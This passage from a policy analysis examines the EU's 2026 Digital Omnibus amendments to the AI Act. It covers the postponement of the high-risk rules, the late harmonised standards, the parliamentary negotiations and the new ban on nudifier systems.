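Lukáš Kačena, who was also at the press conference of 8 January, spoke there for CNAIP in favour of writing AI rules in dialogue with the people who develop and use the technology. Four days later the government decided to appoint him commissioner for AI, Kavalírek's old post. According to *prg.ai Leadership Changes* (2026), Kačena had led prg.ai, a Prague AI association, since April 2022 and would leave on 1 February to take up the post. CNAIP and prg.ai were close, and CNAIP's press contact for the announcement had a prg.ai address.

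Kačena's responsibilities as commissioner include legislation and regulation, according to his slides from 23 March (Kačena (2026), in *AI jako priorita vlády*). So Kačena, who helped to launch Kavalírek's post, is also one of the officials Kavalírek needs to persuade if he wants to put the associations' views on the AI Act to the Czech government.

The timing looks bad, because the government was presumably already considering Kačena when he spoke for a body that was appointing a lobbyist. But CNAIP is a broad platform with members from universities and the state, and he made his remarks in public. There is no evidence that he gave the associations special treatment afterwards. His slides also list dependence on foreign technology among the country's weaknesses, which is not an obvious message for someone who favours Google or Nvidia.

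Few people in the Czech Republic know both AI and EU law well, and the ministry and the associations recruit from the same small group. Petr Očko was a deputy minister at the Ministry of Industry and Trade for many years and has since become director of the confederation.

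## How would the delay work, and is the case for it sound?

Under the committees' version of the delay, the high-risk rules would start on fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the CV-screening tool, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, such as the infusion pump. The Commission's proposal was more complicated and set those only as the latest possible dates.

The case for some delay is good, mainly because the standards were late. But it is stronger for some systems than for others, and the Commission never formally compared a delay of this length with the alternatives.

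### The Commission's conditional timetable

Under the Commission's proposal, the start of the rules depended on a decision by the Commission itself:

1. The Commission would look at whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, guidelines and common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself.
2. If they were, it would adopt a decision confirming this.
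3. The rules would start six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems.
4. If the Commission made no decision, or made it so late that the six or twelve months ran past the latest date, the rules would start on the latest date anyway.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that enough support was available, the provider of the CV-screening tool would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before its latest date. The maker of the infusion pump would have had to comply from 1 March 2028, five months before its latest date.

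Suppose the Commission had confirmed this only on 1 October 2027. Six months from then is 1 April 2028, which is past the latest start date for the CV-screening tool, 2 December 2027. The rules would therefore have applied to the tool on 2 December, two months after the decision. The pump's twelve months would also have run past its latest date, so its maker would have had only ten months.

| Commission's confirmation | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
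|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| None | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A decision would therefore have changed the start date for Annex III systems only if it came before 2 June 2027, and for Annex I systems only if it came before 2 August 2027.

The proposal did not define "adequate". Its wording would apparently have let the Commission start the countdown to companies' duties on the basis of its own guidelines alone, or wait for a full set of standards. The Commission would therefore have decided when those duties began, without a vote by Parliament or the Council.

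### Why Parliament and the Council fixed the dates

Companies could not plan around a Commission decision that might come at any time. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a briefing from an Irish law firm, advised clients to keep preparing for the high-risk rules because nobody knew when the support would be ready, when the Commission would decide or whether the omnibus would pass. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), published two days after the proposal, warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex.

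With a fixed date, a provider knows in 2026 when its documentation, testing and quality management system must be ready. Under the conditional design, it might have had only six months' notice, or less if the decision came late.

The Council chose fixed dates first, and the committees did the same. Under recital 40 of the final text (one of the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose), the Commission should have the support measures in place "in due time", to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. The rules will now apply on the fixed dates even if support measures such as standards and guidance are not ready.

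Business groups disagreed about replacing the link to standards with fixed dates. According to Niestadt, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the same two dates that the legislators chose. This is weak evidence that it influenced them, because the dates were already in the Commission's proposal. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link to standards and guidance. Two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, also supported the link, in an opinion it adopted on the same day IMCO and LIBE voted to drop the link.

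Fixing the dates gave companies more certainty than the Commission's proposal, but it ruled out protecting people a few months earlier if the standards arrived early. Neither version would give companies extra time if the standards were late, because the proposal's latest dates were the same as the fixed ones.

The conditional design also gave anyone who wanted the rules to start later a reason to want the standards to be late, and companies' own experts help write those standards. Fixed dates remove that incentive, unless companies expect late standards to bring a second postponement.

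### What the postponement changes

The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems, from August 2026 to December 2027, and 12 months for Annex I systems, from August 2027 to August 2028. Both are shorter than the flat two-year delay the Czech government asked for in 2025.

From 2 August 2026, without a new law, the provider of a new CV-screening tool would have had to sign a declaration that the tool met every requirement. Nothing would have changed for the infusion pump for another year. Tools already on sale would have stayed outside the rules unless their design changed significantly.

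The delay does more than postpone the rules, because it also widens that exemption for older systems. The Commission's proposal moved the cut-off along with the start date, so the exemption also covers systems that reach the market during the extra 16 months. According to Recital 39 of the final text, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the cut-off can keep selling that model without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

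A company that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to new customers in 2030 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. It is hard to guess how often this will happen, because software companies update their products all the time and a significant change to the design ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But some effects of the delay will last well beyond December 2027, and a company with a finished product has a reason to launch it before then.

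### How late are the standards?

The argument for postponement starts from the missing standards, and the facts support it. Two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, are writing the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. In May 2023, the Commission asked for them by April 2025. When CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, the Commission extended it. Marcelin and Killmayer give the new deadline as August 2025, while slides published by the Council of the European Union give August 2026, but CEN and CENELEC would have missed either one.

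CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up in October 2025 by changing their own procedure. A draft European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national standards bodies and others comment on it, and then a formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" measure that lets them skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version of the standard, so companies may get a first version with known problems.

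The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), dated 30 July, three days before the original deadline, exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 describes how the CV-screening company can organise its procedures and records, but the company also needs to know how to test its training data for bias and how much human oversight is enough.

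EN 18286 did not immediately give companies legal protection, either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each standard against the Act. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission did this for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it five days later. No company could therefore have relied on a harmonised standard for any of the high-risk requirements on 2 August 2026.

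The others were still in development in October, as Marcelin and Killmayer report:

| Subject | Draft standard | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Official Journal reference in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
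| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the drafts, and the risk management draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives the date for risk management. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry in August 2025, so it was more than eight months late.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards might take. CEN and CENELEC were about to start its enquiry in late October 2025, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal a little under a year later. At the same pace, the risk management and cybersecurity standards would be ready around April 2027, giving companies a tight but workable seven or eight months before the Annex III rules start. If an enquiry goes badly, or the Commission finds that a standard does not match the Act, companies may have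 very little time left.

On this estimate, the choice between the two designs made little difference. If the Commission had confirmed in April 2027 that the support was ready, the Annex III rules would have started in October, less than two months before the fixed date.

The standards and guidelines were late, but this hurt others as well as companies, and the institutions were partly to blame. In November 2025 the Commission was still preparing a dozen sets of guidelines. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to adopt common specifications when the standards bodies miss their deadline, and these give companies the same presumption of compliance as the standards would. The Commission could have started work on these specifications in the spring of 2025. The work would have taken time and technical staff, but a partial set by August 2026 might have made a shorter delay possible.

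Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel, whom Niestadt cites, thinks the Commission's process for developing its guidelines takes too long and favours established companies. The standards have raised similar worries. Someone who had been preparing a report on AI standardisation complained to the European Ombudsman after asking the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts on JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The membership of these private bodies' committees matters a good deal if the EU postpones a law until they have explained how to comply with it.

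### Could companies have complied without them?

The Commission next argues that compliance without standards would have cost too much to justify keeping the original date. The provider of the CV-screening tool could have complied without them, but at extra cost. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can show in some other way that its tool is accurate and its data suitable. It also carries out the conformity assessment itself. A large software company could have paid lawyers and engineers to do this in 2026, while a small one would have struggled and might have had to redo some of the work once the standards came out.

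The case for delay is much stronger for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, which are the only Annex III systems that can need certification by an outside body. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider can generally avoid this only by applying harmonised standards or common specifications. Without either, it needs a certification body, and the member states were late in designating those too. A provider that could not find one would have had no legal way to put a new system on the market. Many medical devices also need outside certification, but their deadline was a year later.

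The Commission could have proposed a delay only for systems that depended on outside certification bodies and kept the August 2026 date for the rest. That would have been more complicated, and the CV-screening company would still have lacked standards. But the problem with the certification bodies does not by itself justify a delay for hiring software.

### What the delay saves

The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, as Niestadt reports. Most of the total comes from two measures:

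| Measure | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million |
| New timetable for the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million |
| Extending SME reliefs to small mid-caps | €2.5 million |

More than half the saving therefore did not come from the delay, and the committees wanted to keep a milder form of the literacy duty. The proposal gives a slightly different total saving of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. That range spans €136 million, the same as the range of estimates for the new timetable, so nearly all the uncertainty in the total seems to come from uncertainty about how much the delay would save.

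A delay could save companies money in two ways. They could comply later but more cheaply, by following a standard instead of inventing their own method, which would be a real gain in efficiency. Or they could save money by not checking their systems for 16 months, while job applicants and others bear the risk. This second kind of saving ends when the rules start, so an annual figure is an odd way to describe it.

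The cost of complying is very uncertain. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000, but it acknowledges in its staff working document for the omnibus that several of its original estimates could be too low. The US Chamber of Commerce's figure for a small company is at least thirty times higher. The Chamber had an interest in a high figure, but a gap this large suggests that nobody had a reliable number.

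According to Niestadt, SMEs responding to the Commission's call for evidence asked for more support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, so not all small companies asked for a delay.

Consumer and civil-society groups mostly opposed the omnibus because people would lose protections. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was concerned about the delay and said the proposals went well beyond targeted changes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl regretted the delay and called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The legal researcher Kamrul Faisal criticised the new deadlines while arguing more broadly that the omnibus could weaken the safeguards in EU law.

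Some of the best-known criticism of the omnibus was about parts other than the delay. Joshua Franco of Amnesty International warned that people would have even less protection against harmful AI systems, but he was objecting to weaker transparency requirements, not the delay. Some independent experts considered the longer timetable reasonable, including Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank.

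This criticism does not refute the claim that the standards were late. The disagreement is about who should bear the consequences. Under the original dates, companies would have suffered because the Commission, the standards bodies and the national governments were late. Under the delay, people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits wait longer for protections that legislators promised them in 2024. Data protection and anti-discrimination laws still give them some protection, but do not require the provider of a CV-screening tool to test it before selling it.

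### Would fines have been unfair?

Kavalírek's argument about unfair fines does not appear in the Commission's recital on the dates, but it has obvious appeal. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the limit is the lower of the two.

A company that had made a serious effort to comply would probably not have received a fine like that in August 2026. Authorities have to consider the circumstances, including whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. Some countries, such as the Czech Republic, did not yet have an authority with the power to impose fines.

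The legislators could also have delayed only the fines and kept the requirements on schedule, as they had already done for general-purpose models in the same law. The rules for those models started to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. A similar year without fines for high-risk systems would have given companies time to learn while still requiring them to manage risks and keep records.

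This would still have required a provider to declare that its system complied, with no standard to check it against, and business customers might have refused to buy a product whose legal status was doubtful. It also would not have helped the biometrics company, which had no certification body. But the unfairness of fines is a reason to hold back fines, and does not show that the requirements had to wait.

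### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally compares the options for a new law and estimates their effects in an impact assessment. It did not make one for the omnibus, partly because it saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But there were other options. Parliament and the Council later replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with a fixed one, and the Commission could also have considered a shorter delay, a delay only for systems that need outside certification, or a year without fines.

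Niestadt cites the Commission's own guidance, which requires an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when the Commission has a choice of policy options. Under an agreement between the EU institutions, there should also generally be one for initiatives in the Commission's work programme, which included the omnibus proposals. In September 2025, Parliament asked for impact assessments of all legislative proposals.

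The Commission could reply that it had already assessed the original AI Act and had published a staff working document with the reasons for each change, stakeholders' views and estimated savings. It was also short of time, because a full assessment can take many months and the omnibus became law only days before the August deadline even without one.

But the staff working document is a poor substitute on the point that matters most for the delay. The Commission expected no change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights because its proposal left the requirements and the list of covered systems unchanged. That reasoning ignores timing. If a requirement protects job applicants from biased software, applying it 16 months later gives them 16 months less protection, and the exemption for systems sold in the meantime reduces their protection further. The effect might be small, but the Commission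 calculated only what companies would save.

### A delay without a reform

Not everyone who thinks the AI Act is too strict welcomed the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes in the omnibus are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only given itself more time. She puts the delay for Annex III systems at seventeen months, but the dates give sixteen.

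Her criticism exposes a weakness in the official case. A delay makes sense if the only problem is that companies do not yet know how to comply, because standards will solve that. But if the requirements themselves cost too much, the CV-screening company will face much the same bill in December 2027, even with standards to follow. The Commission argued for the delay on the first ground, yet it presented the omnibus as a way to make Europe more competitive, which would require lowering costs permanently.

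Calling the omnibus cosmetic is a little harsh, because it does include some simplifications, such as simpler documentation for more companies. The word is fair for the delay itself, which leaves every requirement for the CV-screening tool in place. BEUC would presumably count that in the delay's favour.

The delay could also lead to another. The final text gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for Annex I systems, a year before their rules start. But its guidance on monitoring systems after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III rules start. If that guidance or the remaining standards are late again, companies will be able to make much the same arguments for delay as in 2025. The Commission cannot move the fixed dates by itself, so a second postponement would need another law.

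## How did the centre-right and centre-left agree on a text?

Parliament's negotiators reached a preliminary deal on 11 March 2026, a week before the committees voted. The right got most of what it wanted for products that safety law already covers, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The left got a ban on nudifiers, AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The deal also restored, in weaker form, some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop.

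The delay itself caused little trouble. The dates in the first draft were still there at the end.

### The negotiators

Parliament formally appointed Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as co-rapporteurs on 21 January, according to the committees' final report, European Parliament (2026). The other negotiators were the groups' shadow rapporteurs, whom Stieffatre, in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, lists by committee:

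| Group | IMCO | LIBE |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | Arba Kokalari (Sweden), co-rapporteur | Axel Voss (Germany) |
| S&D | Brando Benifei (Italy) | Kristian Vigenin (Bulgaria) |
| Renew | Svenja Hahn (Germany) | Michael McNamara (Ireland), co-rapporteur |
| Greens/EFA | Kim van Sparrentak (Netherlands) | Markéta Gregorová (Czech Republic) |
| The Left | Leïla Chaibi (France) | Pernando Barrena Arza (Spain) |
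| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Piotr Müller (Poland) | None listed |
| Patriots for Europe | Virginie Joron (France) | Jaroslav Bžoch (Czech Republic) |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | None listed | Mary Khan (Germany) |

The ECR, Patriots for Europe and ESN all sit to the right of the EPP. Benifei had been one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the original AI Act.

### A cautious first draft

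Kokalari and McNamara had different priorities. In January, Kokalari promised on LinkedIn to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules", Agence Europe reported. McNamara thought the EU "must show confidence in its regulatory framework" if it wanted to keep setting global standards, according to the Irish news site Gript. He also said he would not act hastily, *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported on 16 January.

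They finished their draft report fifteen days after their formal appointment. The Dutch version, the European Parliament's *Ontwerpverslag over het voorstel voor een verordening* (2026), is dated 5 February. The draft replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with the fixed dates already in a Council text of 23 January. It also proposed smaller changes on AI literacy, the use of sensitive data to correct bias, certification bodies, cybersecurity and sandboxes.

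According to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, the draft was thin because it contained only what the two rapporteurs could agree on. An earlier article, Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*, described the changes as minor and the first impression as mixed. The rapporteurs mention neither nudifiers nor a new regime for regulated products in their summary of their adjustments. These two subjects, which were central to the later bargain, therefore came up, or at least became prominent, after the draft.

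Kokalari and McNamara declared whose input they had used in preparing the report. The list in the final version has 27 entries, including a couple of repeats. It includes Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral, along with Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, and the home appliance association Applia. It also includes Access Now, European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Ada Lovelace Institute and Save the Children. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic is listed too. The list doesn't show what any of them asked for or how much of it the rapporteurs accepted.

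### More than 400 amendments

Other members then tabled 426 amendments in a few weeks, and Parliament published them in three volumes. The numbering starts at 25, presumably because the rapporteurs' draft had used the first 24 numbers, and ends at 450 in the last volume, the European Parliament's *Amendments 318*.

European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus* sorts many of them by subject, from the point of view of FESI, a sporting goods industry federation. On the dates, the amendments ranged fairly widely:

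- The earliest date that anyone proposed for Annex III systems was 1 December 2026, a delay of only four months.
- Amendment 95 would have delayed only the obligations that depend on technical standards and kept August 2026 for the rest.
- Two amendments would have given Annex III and Annex I systems the same date, 2 August 2028.

One of those last two, amendment 399, reproduced text that FESI had drafted and circulated to members. FESI had also sent the rapporteurs its position paper and taken part in a round table with Voss in early February. Lobbyists in Brussels often suggest drafts, but it is unusual for a lobby to point so openly to its own wording in an amendment. FESI did not get the single date it wanted, and the rapporteurs' dates remained.

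### Products that safety law already covers

The largest dispute was about Annex I, the list of product-safety laws. Kokalari wanted to end the overlap between these laws and the AI Act by moving all twelve laws in Section A, including the one that covers the infusion pump, to Section B, where AI requirements apply mainly through the product laws themselves. After the trilogues, she said Parliament had wanted to "transfer 12 pieces of legislation to sectoral law" and called it "a major battle", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

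Industry had been asking for something similar since at least 2025. In its February position paper, *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the technology federation DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the Commission itself had proposed moving medical devices to Section B. It wanted the same for comparable products. The argument is reasonable, because it is hard to see why a pump should leave Section A while a lift stays, but it equally supports keeping both in Section A.

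Caroli (2026) sets out the case against the move in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. The AI Act applies similar requirements across sectors, and separate AI rules for a dozen kinds of product could easily diverge. The standards bodies, which were already late, would have more work. Manufacturers would not know what each product law required of their AI until the Commission had updated that law.

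The right got nearly everything it wanted in this dispute. Stieffatre, who obtained a copy of the 11 March compromise text, reported in *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* that it would give product laws precedence over the AI Act. The version the committees adopted deletes Section A and moves its contents to Section B. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI features that only add convenience or improve performance generally do not make a product high-risk.

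Defenders of the Act got a safeguard. The report would treat the AI Act's main requirements as essential requirements under the product laws, and the Commission could adopt more detailed rules for each sector. A recital says this is meant to protect the "horizontal nature" of the Act. But those rules could not go further than the AI Act already does.

Caroli thinks the left conceded so much because it expected others to stop the plan. Most member states disliked it and the Commission initially opposed it, so the left could give in to the right in Parliament and expect to lose less in the trilogue. Caroli advised Benifei during the negotiations on the original Act, so she is well placed to judge, but this is her interpretation and not a statement by the S&D. The left's expectation nearly proved wrong in April, when the German government backed the plan.

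### The industry letter and the German manufacturers

Industry lobbied hardest on the same subject. On 12 March, DIGITALEUROPE and dozens of other associations wrote to members of Parliament and the Council. Duball and White count 48 signatories in *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus*, while Agence Europe counts 45 in *Europe’s digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act*. The signatories wanted the August deadline postponed at once and exemptions for companies whose products already come under sectoral rules. They complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" in fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and energy.

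DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) puts this in the context of Europe's economic weakness. It cites the estimate in the Draghi report on EU competitiveness that the EU needs an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, and a separate estimate that regulation of all kinds costs about €500 billion a year. Both figures cover the whole economy, so they do not indicate how much manufacturers would save from the change to Annex I.

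The letter, dated 12 March, came too late to have produced the compromise, because the members' text of 11 March already contained the change to Annex I. It could still have helped to protect the change at the final technical meeting on 13 March, or it may have been aimed mainly at the Council, which agreed its mandate the same day. The associations' earlier lobbying is more likely to have influenced Parliament.

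German manufacturers wanted the same thing. *Digital fitness check*, a German industry position paper, calls for moving the high-risk requirements for Section A products into sectoral legislation. Siemens was among the companies that lobbied hardest to loosen the Act, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. The same article reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz, with Siemens executives beside him, said at the Hannover trade fair in April that industrial AI should be freed from the EU's regulatory constraints.

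But April was after the committee vote, so Merz's campaign helps to explain the trilogues better than the deal of 11 March. No German manufacturer appears on the co-rapporteurs' list of declared input, although companies can also work through European federations such as Orgalim. Bosch and the German digital association Bitkom gave input to the transport committee's opinion, but that committee adopted it on 18 March, a week after the deal, and most vehicles were in Section B anyway.

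### How Grok brought a ban into a simplification bill

The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include a ban on nudifiers. That winter, users of Grok, the AI chatbot on the social platform X, generated sexualised images of real people. In *AI omnibus European Commission confident of agreement*, Pisonero Hernández reports millions of such images of women and minors. The EU opened an investigation, and X said it had blocked such content in countries where it is illegal.

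The omnibus was a convenient place to respond because it was already amending the AI Act, whose Article 5 lists prohibited practices, and because the August deadline meant that Parliament and the Council had to finish it quickly. A separate bill could have taken years. But a proposal meant to reduce the Act's burden now also had to define a new offence for AI companies, with little time to test the wording.

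Stieffatre describes the negotiators as following the Council's example when they added the ban to their text. Children's organisations were also pressing members for more protection. In Eurochild's *Children’s Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 23 February, more than 80 organisations and experts urged IMCO and LIBE not to forget children's rights in the final compromise amendments.

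The German Green member Sergey Lagodinsky wanted a broader purpose for the ban. Duball and White report that he told Politico the effort was "not only about Grok" and concerned how much power to give AI "to degrade people". According to the committees' report, the ban would cover systems that make realistic images or videos of sexually explicit activities or of an identifiable person's intimate parts, without consent. Duball and White give almost the same wording, citing Politico, which had it before publication.

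The ban would not apply to providers of ordinary image generators if they had effective measures to prevent such images and continuing misuse, and it would not stop companies from developing the underlying capabilities. This exception probably made the ban easier for the EPP and Renew to accept, since a company such as Google could keep selling an image generator if it had good safeguards. It also left regulators to decide which measures were effective enough.

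Caroli describes the ban as what the left "chose to spend its political capital" on. If she is right, the left may have used more of its influence than it needed to. The Council also wanted a ban, other EU and national laws already covered part of the problem, and few politicians would have wanted to defend nudifiers in public, so the EPP gave up rather little by agreeing to it. But nobody could be sure in February that a ban would survive the trilogue, and writing it into Parliament's mandate made that more likely.

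### Literacy, registration and watermarking

On three smaller disputes, the negotiators moved away from the Commission's proposal and back towards the original Act:

| Dispute | Commission's proposal | Some members' alternatives | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Authorities encourage companies to train staff | Keep a duty on companies | Companies must support staff literacy, but need not guarantee a particular level |
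| Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | End it | Keep it, with simpler procedures | Keep it, with a shorter form |
| Marking the output of AI generators already on the market | From 2 February 2027 | No extra time after August 2026 | From 2 November 2026 |

The literacy compromise is close to the middle. The original Act required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the compromise, the employer using the CV-screening tool would have to take steps to help its recruiters understand it, such as running a course, but would not be in breach just because one of them learned little. The Commission would have to publish guidance on what is expected.

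Civil society cared most about registration. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider that judged its CV-screening tool not to be high-risk would no longer have to enter it in the public database. On 10 February, in Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* (2026), organisations and individuals asked legislators to reject this change. The call had 60 signatories, including some independent public authorities, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus*.

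They argued that the public would have no way of knowing which providers had exempted themselves, so a rejected job applicant could hardly challenge the decision. They also argued in their letter, reproduced in epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*, that providers who comply could lose business to competitors who wrongly claim the exemption. This was a good argument to put to a centre-right group because it is about fair competition.

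The letter's signatories got most of what they wanted. The committees kept registration and removed two items from the information that providers must submit, which is close to what one member had proposed in amendment 66. The rapporteurs had not listed registration among the changes in their draft, so the negotiators probably settled it after the letter arrived. The letter may have had some influence, but several members had also tabled amendments to keep registration.

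Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for technology companies, told Duball and White that keeping registration missed "an opportunity for meaningful simplification". He also objected to the new watermarking date, which he expected to create legal uncertainty and extra work.

### The last week

The deal of 11 March left some details unsettled. McNamara told Duball and White that "some technical negotiations are still ongoing", and Stieffatre reported that one more technical meeting was planned for 13 March.

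One of the last difficult points was sensitive data. To check whether a CV-screening tool discriminates against an ethnic group, its provider may need data on people's ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects especially strongly. In their first draft, Kokalari and McNamara accepted the Commission's plan to allow the use of such data to check any AI system for bias, but only as an exception. The text of 11 March then dropped a requirement of "strict" necessity for systems that are not high-risk.

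The committees' final text is a compromise between those who wanted flexibility and those who wanted protection. For high-risk systems, providers may use the data only when strictly necessary. For other systems, the main provision omits the word "strictly", though a recital keeps it. Companies can still use the data only exceptionally, with the same safeguards, and only to address biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

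On 18 March the committees adopted all the compromise amendments, according to European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus*.

### Could the EPP have passed a text without the S&D?

The EPP could have done so in the committees, but only just. The roll call in the committees' report shows how many members of each group took part in the vote, which gives a rough idea of the alternatives. If all 118 members had voted for or against, a text would have needed 60 votes.

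| Possible majority | Members present |
|---|---|
| EPP, S&D and Renew | 73 |
| EPP, Renew and ECR | 60 |
| EPP, ECR, Patriots for Europe and ESN | 60 |
| EPP, ECR and Patriots for Europe | 55 |

Without Renew, the EPP would have needed every member of every group to its right, including the ESN, which contains the German AfD. One defection could have defeated the text, and one EPP member voted against even the compromise. An alliance with Renew and the ECR would have had just as narrow a majority, and would have required Renew to drop the centrist deal that McNamara, one of its members, was negotiating.

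The threat was more serious in the full Parliament, where the EPP and the groups to its right have a majority with some votes to spare. They had used that majority in November 2025 to pass Parliament's position on weakening the corporate sustainability rules, after a deal with the centrist groups failed. The S&D's negotiators knew the same could happen to the AI Act.

The Greens say the EPP did turn to the far right the following month. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), a press release from 29 April, van Sparrentak accused the EPP of using a far-right majority to hold up the trilogue over the exemption for industry. Gregorová blamed the EPP "and part of Renew". They were opponents writing in anger after twelve hours of talks. Their complaint suggests that the other groups took the possibility of such a majority seriously, but it does not prove that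 the EPP made the same threat in March.

It is harder to tell whether fear of a right-wing majority influenced the S&D in March. Caroli says the left was clearly in the minority and had to choose what to fight for, which is consistent with that fear. But she gives more weight to the left's expectation that the Council would block the product exemption. Probably both mattered. If the S&D had walked away, it might have lost on products anyway and had less say over registration, literacy and the wording of the ban.

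The EPP also had good reasons to want the S&D's support. A mandate with a narrow majority that depended on the far right could have been voted down in plenary, and a failed vote in March would have made the August deadline very hard to meet. Companies wanted the delay above all, so the EPP could not spend much time on the rest of the text.

### Kokalari's and McNamara's accounts

The two co-rapporteurs described the result differently in the European Parliament press release on the vote. Kokalari talked about companies. She wanted rules that "remove overlaps with sectoral legislation" and did not punish those "who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". She also wanted companies to know whether they were high-risk. She did not mention nudifiers there.

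McNamara called the compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties" and singled out the nudifier ban as something that citizens expected. He did not mention product rules. His wording was also more modest than Kokalari's. He said he was glad that a compromise had been possible, while she presented the text as part of a programme to make Europe competitive.

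## What else did the committees' text change?

Apart from the delay, the committees' biggest change would stop most of the AI Act from applying directly to AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products covered by Section A of Annex I. The committees also wanted to ban nudifiers, and they rejected or softened several of the Commission's simplifications.

The committees tabled their report (A10-0073/2026) on 19 March, according to PPC Land (2026). The member states' ambassadors had endorsed the Council's mandate six days earlier, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026).

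*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a comparison table from the trilogues dated 8 May, sets the competing texts side by side. For Parliament it uses the version that the plenary adopted on 26 March, when members approved the amendments IMCO and LIBE had drafted, as reported in MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus* (2026). These are the main differences:

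| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission | Council | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products under Section A | Act applies directly | Keep, with simpler rules for certification bodies | Keep, with guidance on avoiding duplicate work | Move all twelve laws to Section B |
| Nudifiers | No specific ban | No change | Ban, plus a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material | Ban |
| Marking the output of generators already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 November 2026 |
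| AI literacy | Companies must ensure it as far as they can | Authorities encourage it | Authorities encourage it | Companies must support it |
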